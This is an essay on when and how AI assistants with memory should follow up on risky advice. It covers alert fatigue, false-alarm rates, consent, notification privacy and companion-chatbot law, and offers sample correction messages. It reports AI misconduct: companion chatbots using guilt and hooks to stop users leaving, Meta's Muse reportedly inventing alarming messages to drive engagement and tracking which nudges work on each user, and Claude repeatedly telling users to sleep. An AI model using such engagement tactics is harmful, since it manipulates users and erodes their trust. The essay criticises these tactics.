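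When the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports an objection from David Gewirtz of ZDNET that being warned every time may not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help. But a notice could be useful for a record of advice. The assistant could offer to keep a note about the ibuprofen until the user stops taking it, and explain why. The user could then accept this one record without letting the assistant remember everything about their health.

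OpenAI says the safety exception that lets ChatGPT use some of a user's history when memory is off also applies in temporary chats, which do not create or update memories. There is a good case for this exception when someone's life may be in immediate danger. Extending it to all risky advice would be much harder to justify, because it would then cover most answers about medicines and many about money, and turning memory off would have very little effect.

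A follow-up would also be more noticeable than OpenAI's current safety summaries, which change the tone of a reply in ways the user may never realize. Someone who turned memory off and then got a message about last month's ibuprofen would reasonably conclude that the setting doesn't work. Turning memory off should therefore turn off advice records too. OpenAI could still correct its worst mistakes without those records, because turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in the user's history. If the company learned that a model had given many people the same dangerous advice, it could search those chats to find the people who received it.

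In both Claude and ChatGPT, a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Advice records should instead be deleted along with the chat, because someone who deletes a chat about a medical problem probably wants it gone. This means the assistant will miss some follow-ups that were needed. If the advice could still cause harm, the product could show the warning one last time before deleting the chat.

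Regulators have begun to set out what they expect of proactive assistants. Meta launched Muse in the UK on November 24, 2026, and the country's data protection regulator (the ICO) and consumer protection regulator both issued statements that day. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) calls for privacy to be built into such products from the outset. It says users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Including the wider public matters for advice records, because a user who asks about their father's back may add his medicines to a record he doesn't know exists. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

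The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, wants people to be told at the right time what an agent can access and do without asking. CMA (2026) also says that suppliers must understand and act on their products' risks, and keep customers' safety and interests central to the design "on an ongoing basis". Neither the CMA nor the data protection regulator mentions returning to old advice. But a company could cite the CMA's statement as a reason to look for dangerous advice it has already given. It could also cite the data protection regulator's statement as a reason to let users decide whether it keeps the records it would need to do this.

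A further problem with financial advice is that some companies may decide it is safer not to keep a record of it. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports a warning from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, that technology firms must assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial advice. A firm is not exempt because it calls itself a technology provider. A record that an assistant told someone to move their savings into a particular fund would let the assistant correct the advice later, but it would also be evidence that the company gave financial advice.

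## Deciding when to speak up and how

Rechecking old advice will rarely produce certainty. The assistant might conclude that the user probably still takes ibuprofen and possibly takes warfarin, and it then has to decide whether to say anything. In general, a follow-up is worth sending when

*p* × *h* × *e* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the risk is live, *h* is the harm to expect from a live risk if nobody intervenes, *e* is the chance that the message averts this harm, and *c* is the cost of interrupting the user. Harm and cost must be in the same units, such as minutes of the user's time.

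Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious bleed is as bad as losing 100 days, or roughly 100,000 waking minutes, and that one in 100 people who keep taking both drugs would have one. Then *h* is 1,000 minutes. If a message prevents half of these bleeds, it saves a person at risk an average of 500 minutes. A message that takes one minute to read is therefore worth sending if the chance that the person is still at risk is above one in 500.

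In the packing-list chat, the user has just mentioned warfarin. Even if only one in five such users still takes the ibuprofen, the chance that the user is at risk is 100 times the threshold. On day five, when the user has said nothing about other medicines, that chance is at most the share of such users who also take a blood thinner. If that share were one in 500, the check-in would barely be worth sending, and some of the people who received it would never have bought the ibuprofen.

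This reasoning comes from older work on software that acts without being asked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email software Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule an appointment. It then decided whether to open the calendar by considering four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user did or did not want it to. The values assigned to these outcomes determine the probability above which acting does better on average than not acting.

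The same method gives the rule for follow-ups. If there is no live risk, speaking is worse than staying silent by *c*. If there is one, speaking is better by *e* × *h* − *c*. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or *c* / (*c* + *e* × *h* − *c*), which simplifies to *c* / (*e* × *h*). The assistant should therefore speak when *p* is above this threshold, or equivalently when *p* × *e* × *h* is greater than *c*.

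LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was moderate, and opened the calendar when it was high. An assistant could handle check-ins and corrections the same way. Telling someone who doesn't take warfarin to stop taking ibuprofen deprives them of pain relief, while asking takes a few seconds. The assistant should ask which pill the user takes if they have mentioned only "a pill for my heart", and warn them if they have named warfarin.

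### How many messages would be false alarms

Because most advice is harmless, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that an assistant gives a million pieces of advice and 1% of them still pose a risk. A detector catches 90% of these 10,000 risks, so the assistant sends 9,000 warranted messages and misses 1,000 cases. The detector also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000 pieces of advice, which adds 49,500 false alarms. Only about 15% of the 58,500 messages are warranted. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to about 65%.

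| Advice with a live risk | False-alarm rate | Messages sent | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 13,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50,850 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5,895 | 15% |

Hospital software has produced similar proportions. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts against patients' records and found that 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

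A stricter detector also misses more live risks. Suppose that cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% reduced the share of live risks it caught from 90% to 60%. The assistant would send 44,550 fewer false alarms but miss 3,000 more live risks, or about 15 fewer needless messages for each extra miss.

A false alarm takes the user a minute to read and also makes them less likely to read the next warning. If we counted only the reading time, all of these detectors would be worth using, because even when 2% of messages are warranted, that is ten times the threshold of one in 500. The rule would then appear to favor messaging people about almost any serious risk, however unlikely.

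### Why the cost rises with repetition

Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses, and they dismiss most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible, and in the studies where experts checked them, between 29% and 100% were judged appropriate. But doctors also dismissed alerts that mattered, and all five studies that looked at drug injuries linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries.

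Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Someone who has taken ibuprofen with warfarin for two weeks without trouble might also say they tolerate it, so a correction should explain that feeling well doesn't mean the combination is safe.

This *alert fatigue* has two common explanations. One is overload, in which people get too many uninformative alerts to pick out the important ones. The other is desensitization, in which any alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians had received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

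Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But their acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time. This suggests that users might keep reading an assistant's warnings for years if most were informative and few were repeats.

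The study compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally change how many alerts they got, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Earlier research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

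Timing matters too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Someone who opens an assistant to ask for a recipe might dismiss a warning for the same reason. LookOut waited before offering help, and waited longer after a long email than after a short one. An assistant could answer the recipe question first and then raise its earlier advice about ibuprofen, unless the user might need to act before reading a recipe.

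Some of the hospital staff felt little alert fatigue because the alerts were so poor that the staff had stopped relying on them. A company should therefore not assume that users who don't complain about follow-ups are reading them.

The rule can account for this by adding the expected value of lost future warnings to *c*. Suppose that future warnings would save a typical user 100 minutes' worth of harm, and that one false alarm makes one user in 50 turn notifications off. This adds two minutes to *c*, for a total of three. If a fifth false alarm in a month makes one user in five turn them off, *c* for that message is 21 minutes. The threshold then rises from 0.2% to about 4%, so a detector whose messages are warranted 15% of the time is still worth using, but one at 2% is not.

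### A reminder without the facts

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit said Claude kept telling them to go to sleep. Claude told one of them to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight", and another said it often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found the reminders thoughtful, others annoying. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models.

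These reports are anecdotal and concern remarks during a conversation, not follow-ups on earlier advice. But they illustrate the risk of expressing concern without the facts to support it. Claude often did not know what time it was. A user who is told in the morning to go to bed learns that the assistant's concern has little to do with their situation, and may take its warning about ibuprofen less seriously.

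### Testing when to stay silent

A detector is useful only if it recognizes when a risk has passed or never existed. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on everyday tasks. Its 1,000 timelines, written partly with language models, each describe 200 events that smart glasses and a phone might record. For example, a user runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery store, where a reminder would help.

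Each scenario has four versions. The assistant should speak up in only one, where the need has arisen, nobody has dealt with it, and the user can now act. In each of the other three, one of these conditions is missing. In the back-pain case, the assistant would have reason to stay silent if it had never suggested ibuprofen, if the user had said they stopped taking it, or if nothing in the conversation related to it.

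When the researchers' system, ProMemAgent, stores an event, a language model lists future situations in which the event might matter, much as an advice record lists what would change the advice. The system also links the event to later ones that resolve or change it. At each new moment, it retrieves ten past events, mostly by comparing the present situation with the predicted ones, and a small language model decides whether to speak.

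ProMemAgent gave 66.7% of the reminders it should have given and spoke in 4.3% of the cases where it should have stayed silent (false alarms). GPT-5.4, which read each user's whole history, gave 77.2% of the needed reminders but had a false-alarm rate of 24%. GPT-4.1 had a false-alarm rate of only 5.3% but gave fewer than half of the needed reminders. When the researchers removed the links to later events, ProMemAgent's false-alarm rate rose to 14.7%, and the share of needed reminders it gave did not increase.

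A quarter of the timelines in the test called for a reminder, but a much smaller share of advice is likely to need a follow-up. If each system's rates in the test held for the million pieces of advice in the example above, about 14% of ProMemAgent's messages would be warranted, compared with about 3% of GPT-5.4's. Xu and colleagues trained ProMemAgent's decision model on other timelines from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over the general models. Newer models would probably do better. Nobody has run this test on risky advice, where a missed reminder could do much more harm than forgetting to buy milk.

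### Whether people act on warnings

Even a well-chosen message prevents harm only if the user acts on it. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about chatbot replies in everyday use. A browser extension had a model from a different company check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude. A small label under the reply showed whether the checker had found a problem, such as overconfidence or possibly made-up information, and users could click it for an explanation. The extension hid the results of its checks for the first week and showed them in the second.

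Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behavior changed much less. After a flagged reply, they asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They mostly carried on with the task or changed the subject. The logs could not show whether they checked claims elsewhere.

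The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, nearly all for minor problems, so users could ignore many of the warnings. Even so, 33 participants thought the frequency was about right. They rated 67% of the warnings they gave feedback on as helpful, and 80% of those about relying on a chatbot for medical or legal judgment. But the researchers paid them to rate warnings, and one week is too short to show whether participants would have tired of the warnings.

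The lack of a warning also affected some participants, one of whom said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This supports the concern that users will treat an assistant's silence as a sign that its earlier advice was safe. The checker was far from reliable enough to justify that trust. On 100 conversations the researchers had labeled by hand, it agreed with them on whether there was a problem 75% of the time, and a second person agreed 71% of the time.

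A warning that a reply may be overconfident leaves the user to work out what to do. In a correction about ibuprofen, the assistant can name the drug and tell the user to stop taking it, so the correction could well change behavior more often. But the study is a reason not to judge follow-ups by whether users say they are helpful.

### Choosing the channel

The assistant should generally use the least intrusive channel that is likely to work while the risk lasts. The options below are ordered from least to most intrusive.

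| Channel | What it costs the user | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-netting in the first answer | A few more lines to read | The assistant knows the danger at the time, and the user remembers the warning | The assistant has made a mistake it hasn't noticed |
| A remark when the user returns | A few seconds and perhaps a change of subject | The user comes back within the risk window | The harm comes first |
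| An agreed reminder | A question at the time and an expected message later | The assistant can predict when the risk will need another look | The danger comes to light unexpectedly |
| An unprompted message | An interruption, and possibly a loss of privacy | The risk is serious and the user may not return in time | The user has turned notifications off or ignores them |
| Contacting a person the user has named | Private information reaches someone else | The user is in grave danger and may be unable to respond | The contact is away, or is part of the problem |

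Safety-netting should accompany almost any risky advice because it takes little effort. But users would skip the warnings if every answer had a long list of them, so the assistant should include only the few that could prevent serious harm.

Suppose someone uses the assistant only occasionally and has a one-in-five chance of returning in time. If half of users heed the remark when they see it, waiting for this person to return prevents only 10% of the harm, while an unprompted message might prevent 40%. With the earlier figure of 1,000 minutes of harm, the message prevents 300 more minutes than waiting does when the risk is live. Under the rule, a message that takes one minute of the user's time is worth sending if the chance of a live risk is above one in 300. If it takes 21 minutes, the chance must be above 7%. The chance is about 20% for the user who mentioned warfarin while packing, so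 that user should get the message in either case.

Most of these bleeds would not happen within hours, so the assistant could wait a little to see whether the user comes back before sending a notification. It could also hold the notification until daytime. Neither delay would be acceptable if the user might be about to take a dangerous dose.

A check-in is much less awkward if the user has agreed to it in advance. After recommending ibuprofen, the assistant might offer to ask in ten days whether the user still needs it. The message then won't come as a surprise, and the user doesn't have to foresee the danger, as they would to set a reminder themselves. If they decline, the assistant knows they don't want a check-in. But users would soon start dismissing these offers if one followed every answer, so the assistant should make one only when the advice carries a serious risk that may change.

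An assistant is rarely justified in contacting someone other than the user. An adult who has received a clear warning about ibuprofen can decide what to do, and telling a relative would reveal what medicines they take. The case of the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide is harder because, once he was psychotic, a person he trusted might have got him to a hospital when a message from the assistant could not. The assistant would still have needed strong evidence that he was in danger and permission he had given before he became ill. ChatGPT lets users name a contact for a suicidal crisis, but naming one does not give permission to tell that person about the user's diet or medicines.

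### Consent and stopping on request

If corrections and check-ins have separate controls, they can have different defaults. When memory is on, it makes sense for corrections of dangerous advice to be on by default, since few people would want the maker to conceal a serious mistake. Check-ins should stay off until the user agrees to them. It is best to ask just after the assistant gives risky advice, when the user can see what it would check and why, rather than through a list of settings on the first day.

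People could also choose how cautious the assistant should be. LookOut let users set the probabilities at which it would ask or act, and the Safety Nudges extension had a sensitivity setting with five levels. But few people could say whether they want to hear about a 2% risk or only a 10% risk. They would find it easier to choose whether to hear only about dangers that need action or about possible dangers too.

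When a user says "stop asking about my back", the assistant has to remember the request in later conversations so that the user doesn't have to repeat it. *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic lets people read, edit or delete each topic file in Claude's memory. Deleting the file about back pain might end the questions, but it could also remove facts the assistant would need to correct its earlier advice, so users should be able to stop the questions without deleting anything.

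The right response is less clear if the user later mentions warfarin. They had asked the assistant to stop asking about their back and could not have had this danger in mind, so it should warn them about the danger once. If they reply that they know about the risk and don't want to discuss it, the assistant should not raise it again unless something important changes. When it first agrees to stop, the assistant can say that it won't ask about their back again but will still correct advice that turns out to be dangerous. Users should be able to refuse these corrections too.

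If the user doesn't reply to a check-in, the assistant should usually not send another. A correction about a serious danger may be worth repeating once, preferably when the user next opens the app, since that interrupts them less than a second notification. The findings on repeated alerts suggest that the user would mostly learn to ignore further messages.

### Notifications other people may see

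A notification can appear on a locked phone, a watch, a family tablet or a laptop that someone is using to give a presentation. A message that names warfarin reveals a medical condition to anyone who sees it, and a message about leaving a violent partner could put the user in danger. The harm a message might cause belongs in *c*, and in the second case it could easily exceed the harm the message would prevent. The assistant should raise such advice only in a conversation the user has opened, and even then it should not assume the user is alone.

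Leaving out all detail creates a different problem, because "I have something important to tell you" resembles the messages that companies send to bring people back to an app. The notification can instead say what kind of message it is without giving the subject:

> Safety correction to advice I gave you on May 3. Please read today.

The details can then appear after the user unlocks the phone. People who live alone or don't mind others knowing could choose to see the whole warning on the lock screen, where they are more likely to read it.

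### What to write

The assistant should tell the user what prompted a follow-up. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, chief AI scientist Josh Joseph points out that chatbots don't flag which memories they are using. Someone who once mentioned worrying about money might later get career advice that favors high salaries without knowing why. If the assistant names the earlier chat and the detail that changed its advice, the user can see at once whether it has made a mistake, such as assuming that their father's warfarin is theirs.

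A good correction for the back-pain case might read:

> I need to correct my May 3 suggestion to take ibuprofen for your back. You've since mentioned that you take warfarin, and taking the two together can cause serious bleeding, even if you feel fine. If you're still taking ibuprofen, I recommend stopping and asking a pharmacist or doctor today what you can use instead. It's important to keep taking the warfarin unless your doctor tells you to stop. If you have black stools or vomit blood, you need emergency help immediately. If you've already stopped the ibuprofen and feel well, you don't need to reply.

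The sentence about continuing warfarin matters because a frightened user might stop the wrong drug and risk a stroke. If the user had mentioned warfarin in the first chat, the assistant should also say that it made a mistake, without a long apology that delays the warning.

A bad message might read:

> Hi! How's your back feeling? Some painkillers don't mix well with certain medicines, so it's a good idea to check with a professional. Want to try some new stretches?

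The opening question would not reveal a hidden bleed. The message names neither drug and doesn't mention that the assistant recommended one of them. The user is likely to respond to the offer of stretches and keep taking ibuprofen.

When the assistant has no evidence that the user takes warfarin, it should ask rather than warn:

> On May 3, I suggested ibuprofen for your back, but I didn't ask about your other medicines. If you're still taking it, do you also take a blood thinner such as warfarin, or have you ever had a stomach ulcer? I can stop these check-ins if you prefer.

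## When check-ins serve engagement

If a company judged follow-ups by reply rate, the vague message offering new stretches would probably score higher than the correction about ibuprofen. The vague message includes a question and a suggested next step, while the correction contains everything the user needs and a note that they don't have to reply. Someone who reads the correction, stops taking the tablets and calls a pharmacist may not open the app again for a week, which would look like a failure in the company's usage figures.

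*Engagement-seeking* is behavior whose effect or purpose is to make people use a product more, whether or not they benefit. It can be hard to distinguish from care. An assistant might send the same "How's your back?" because it gave earlier advice without asking about blood thinners, or because the user has not opened the app since Tuesday.

Companies have a financial reason to blur the difference between check-ins that help users and check-ins that keep them engaged. A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time with its products, and it can also learn from what they say. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would start using conversations with its Meta AI assistant to target ads, so someone who asked about a family vacation might see hotel ads. Meta told Fortune that ads would not appear inside the conversations. A company that sells subscriptions doesn't earn more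 from each extra visit, but people who stop using a product tend to cancel it.

Check-ins can become manipulative without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose a team repeatedly tests two versions of a check-in and keeps the one that brings more people back. After a few rounds, the messages will become more intriguing and less complete, because a complete message gives people less reason to open the app. Lange's fiduciary duty of loyalty would forbid putting the company's interests first in this way, but the team might sincerely believe that more replies mean more people helped.

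### Meta's chatbots that wrote first

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for a Meta project to have chatbots message users first. Meta was working with Alignerr, a data-labeling company, to train chatbots that people had created in Meta's AI Studio. The chatbots would remember earlier conversations and refer to them in their messages. According to the guidelines, the project's purpose was to provide value to users and help "improve re-engagement and user retention".

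Meta said chatbot follow-ups would let people keep exploring topics that interested them. A chatbot could send a follow-up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another. In one example, a movie-themed chatbot asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks and offered recommendations.

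These limits are quite restrained, and stopping after one unanswered message is a sensible rule for safety check-ins too. But the other two rules select people by how much they have used the chatbot, which has little to do with risk. Someone who asked a single question about back pain would never qualify, however dangerous the answer. The 14 days run from a conversation, but how long someone is at risk depends on the harm. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide was still taking it after three months.

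The soundtrack message is harmless, and some people would enjoy it. Problems start if a company uses the same system for safety messages, because both kinds of message would then share a channel, timing rules and probably a measure of success.

### What happens when users say goodbye

The best experimental evidence that emotional messages can prolong use comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps for replies that might pressure or tempt the user to stay. Some companions made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some ignored the goodbye and kept talking.

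In five of the apps, about 37% of replies used one of these tactics. Flourish, the well-being app that Cachia and colleagues tested on students, was the sixth app and used none. So an app can offer a friendly chatbot without using these tactics.

The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with an AI companion, said goodbye, and were randomly assigned either a neutral reply or one that used one of the tactics. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple is large partly because people have little reason to continue after a neutral farewell, so even a short extra exchange counts as a big increase. But because of the random assignment, the difference is good evidence that the tactics caused people to stay.

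People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there. Some of the extra messages were presumably complaints. In another experiment, participants saw the tactics as manipulative and were more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A company that measured only session length would count the tactics as a success and might not notice the damage until later.

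These experiments tested replies sent seconds after a goodbye, so they don't show how people respond to a notification three days later. The closest equivalent is a notification such as "I have something important to tell you", which also relies on curiosity. It would probably get more people to open the app than a notification that gives the kind of message and its date.

### Memory and longer use

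Assistants with memory tend to hold longer conversations, but it isn't clear that memory is the reason. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues analyzed 4,415 phone calls between an AI system and 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. The system could bring up things a patient had told it in earlier calls, such as a hobby or a worry about a medicine. Each such reference was associated with a call about two and a half minutes longer.

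A longer call also gives the system more chances to mention something from an earlier one, and a patient who hangs up after a minute gives it almost none. Among calls that ran to the end, the difference shrank to about half a minute per reference. Sanz Ausin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could run in either direction. They argue that memory probably does prolong calls, because even among the 250 calls that contained references, those with more references were longer. But the same pattern would appear if longer calls left more room for references. The confidence interval they print for those 250 calls also doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

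The same study found no link between memory and patient satisfaction, but so few calls used memory that it could easily have missed one. Hippocratic AI, which makes the system, funded the study and employs most of the researchers. The researchers treat longer calls as a sign of "genuine patient engagement" and suggest that health care organizations focus on such measures when improving memory. A longer call would be a poor goal for a follow-up about ibuprofen, because the patient needs to hear only one warning and might reasonably want to hang up after that.

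Sanz Ausin and colleagues also cite a trial by McFadyen and colleagues in which people used an AI therapy app 2.4 times as often, and for 3.8 times as long, as others used a digital workbook. Memory was only one of many differences between the two. A better test would give everyone the same assistant, turn memory on for a random half, and measure both use and benefit.

### A year with Character.AI

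Check-ins increase use, which would matter less if more use were reliably good for people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. About a year later, 439 of them completed a second survey, including 108 who no longer used the chatbots.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and they confided in the chatbots more and used them more for companionship. The pattern also appeared among people who had not come for companionship, so it is somewhat relevant to general assistants. People who used the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

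The associations were small. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation heavier was associated, through reduced contact with others, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The study also cannot show which came first, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the later measurements of chatbot use and well-being. Someone who had just moved to a new city might have fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of it.

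The people who completed the second survey were not typical either. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start and those with higher well-being were both less likely to complete it. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences as far as their data allowed. Their study does not support the assumption that people who return to a chatbot more often are better off, which a company would need to use its return rate as evidence that check-ins help. The study also does not show that chatbots make people unhappy, and it did not examine unprompted messages.

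### The criticism of Muse

Prompts meant to keep people engaged seem to have produced false alarms in Meta's Muse AI agent. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees reported unwanted behavior. Muse was giving one man weather and tide updates for fishing when it told him the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never shared an account or discussed banking with it. He feared that it was sending him somebody else's information.

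A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse appeared to be inventing such messages because its built-in prompts were designed to engage users between sessions. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that the inventions leaned toward "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety". Meta's spokesperson called the cases isolated incidents and said that many were hallucinations, which the company had already addressed. The company also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Paul could not establish whether the bank balances were real.

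If the team member was right, the prompts led Muse to write an alarming message when it had nothing to report. An assistant told to check in with every user each week might likewise warn someone about an interaction between drugs they don't take, just to have a reason to write.

Critics also object to how much access Muse asks for. When WIRED tested it, Muse repeatedly pushed the user to connect email, bank accounts and documents, and had no option to turn its memory off completely, according to Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026). A security consultant quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) would not trust Meta with this much access because of its record with personal data. EPIC, an American privacy organization, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may lead people to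 think that such a product has a duty to act in their interest.

Meta replies that users control their own Muse and choose what it can see. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said that the company designed Muse for privacy from the start and will offer a version whose data even Meta can't read. This control is valuable, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about pressure, because a person who has declined three times to connect their bank account is still in control and may give in the fourth time.

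Access to a user's inbox can also improve follow-up, for instance by revealing a prescription the user never mentions in a chat. This makes safety an especially persuasive reason to ask for access, and so an easy one to abuse. The assistant could find out whether the user takes a blood thinner by asking them, without opening their inbox. If it does ask for access, it should explain which risk it would check and accept a refusal.

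### How a check-in could manipulate

The simplest way to bring someone back is to exaggerate the danger. A true warning about ibuprofen and warfarin is already frightening, so a system rewarded for replies would not have to invent anything. It could present a possible risk as certain, or leave out that the user can stop taking the ibuprofen. "Your painkiller could be causing internal bleeding. Open the app to find out more" is accurate for some people, but it doesn't tell them what to do. Someone who is at work and can't open the app may be scared for hours.

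An assistant with memory can choose the appeal that works on a particular person. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can find in its files. The instructions direct Muse to infer users' unstated goals and track which prompts work on them. One example entry reads: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Agents also pass on lessons, with names removed, about when their nudges are most persuasive. Meta did not dispute these findings. It told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to people to help them, and that users can tell it to forget things. Meta also says it doesn't share Muse's data with its advertising system.

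Remembering when a user tends to respond can be harmless, since someone who works nights would rather get a correction at 10 PM than at 10 AM. But a person may also respond late in the evening because they are tired or lonely, and an assistant can't tell these reasons apart from a record of what works on them. If it knows that someone fears failing at work, it could mention that fear in every message about their career, and they would probably keep reading. An honest follow-up about a job contract would use the memory of the contract and leave out the fear.

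A message can also make the user feel watched over or indebted. "I've been worrying about your back all week" suggests that somebody has made an effort, and most people feel they should answer a friend who has, but the software hasn't spent the week worrying. TIME found that Muse is instructed to "strengthen your relationship" with users and, in voice mode, to avoid mentioning that it isn't human. A user who feels they owe the assistant a reply may keep answering check-ins they no longer want, or find it harder to turn them off.

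Warmth isn't always manipulative. Motto and Bostrom's letters to former psychiatric patients expressed concern and asked for nothing in return. An assistant can also be kind without claiming feelings or effort, for example by saying it is sorry its advice was wrong.

### Why not ban unprompted messages?

A ban would be simple to enforce and would end all of these abuses in notifications. It would also stop the correction from reaching the person who is taking ibuprofen with warfarin and won't open the app for a month. Regulators might underestimate this harm, because people can show a reporter an annoying notification but not a warning that was never sent.

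A ban would not remove the incentive either. The company could make the same appeals during conversations, as the companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study did when users tried to leave.

This is a good argument against banning every unprompted message, but it doesn't justify the kind of messages Meta planned in 2025. Warnings about old advice should be rare. The stricter detector in the earlier example would send about 14,000 messages per million pieces of advice, so someone who asked for advice twice a week would get about three every two years. A company could keep sending these warnings and still give up weekly check-ins that aren't prompted by a particular risk. If a user's assistant sends "safety" messages every few days, either its detector is poor or the messages have another purpose.

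### What the law restricts

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for companion chatbots, and only some of those rules cover messages that bring people back. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if users could be misled, have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have restricted features that encourage people to use the chatbot more, and the final law does not stop a companion chatbot from inviting a user back.

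New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. It doesn't restrict invitations to return. The law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant would move closer to that definition if it regularly asked how the user was feeling, but not if it only sent factual corrections.

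Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, addresses the problem most directly, though only for minors. From January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a child. These include prompting the child to return for emotional support or companionship, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave. Oregon's SB 1546, also from 2026, restricts ways of keeping minors engaged.

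China published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited providers from designing products to create emotional dependence or replace human contact. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred AI companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The prohibition on designing for dependence could cover a campaign of messages meant to make people dependent, but the rule about leaving applies to the conversation, not to a notification sent the next day.

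| Law | Does it restrict messages that prompt a return? | What about a safety message? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | Nothing prevents it, and operators must respond to suicidal users |
| New York's companion law | No, though unprompted emotional questions help define a companion | Nothing prevents it, and operators must respond to suicidal users |
| Washington HB 2225 | Yes, for minors, if the message invites them back for emotional support or companionship | A factual warning falls outside the restriction, but an emotional check-in may not |
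| China's rules, as drafted | Only indirectly, through the ban on designing for dependence | The draft required human intervention when a user threatened suicide |

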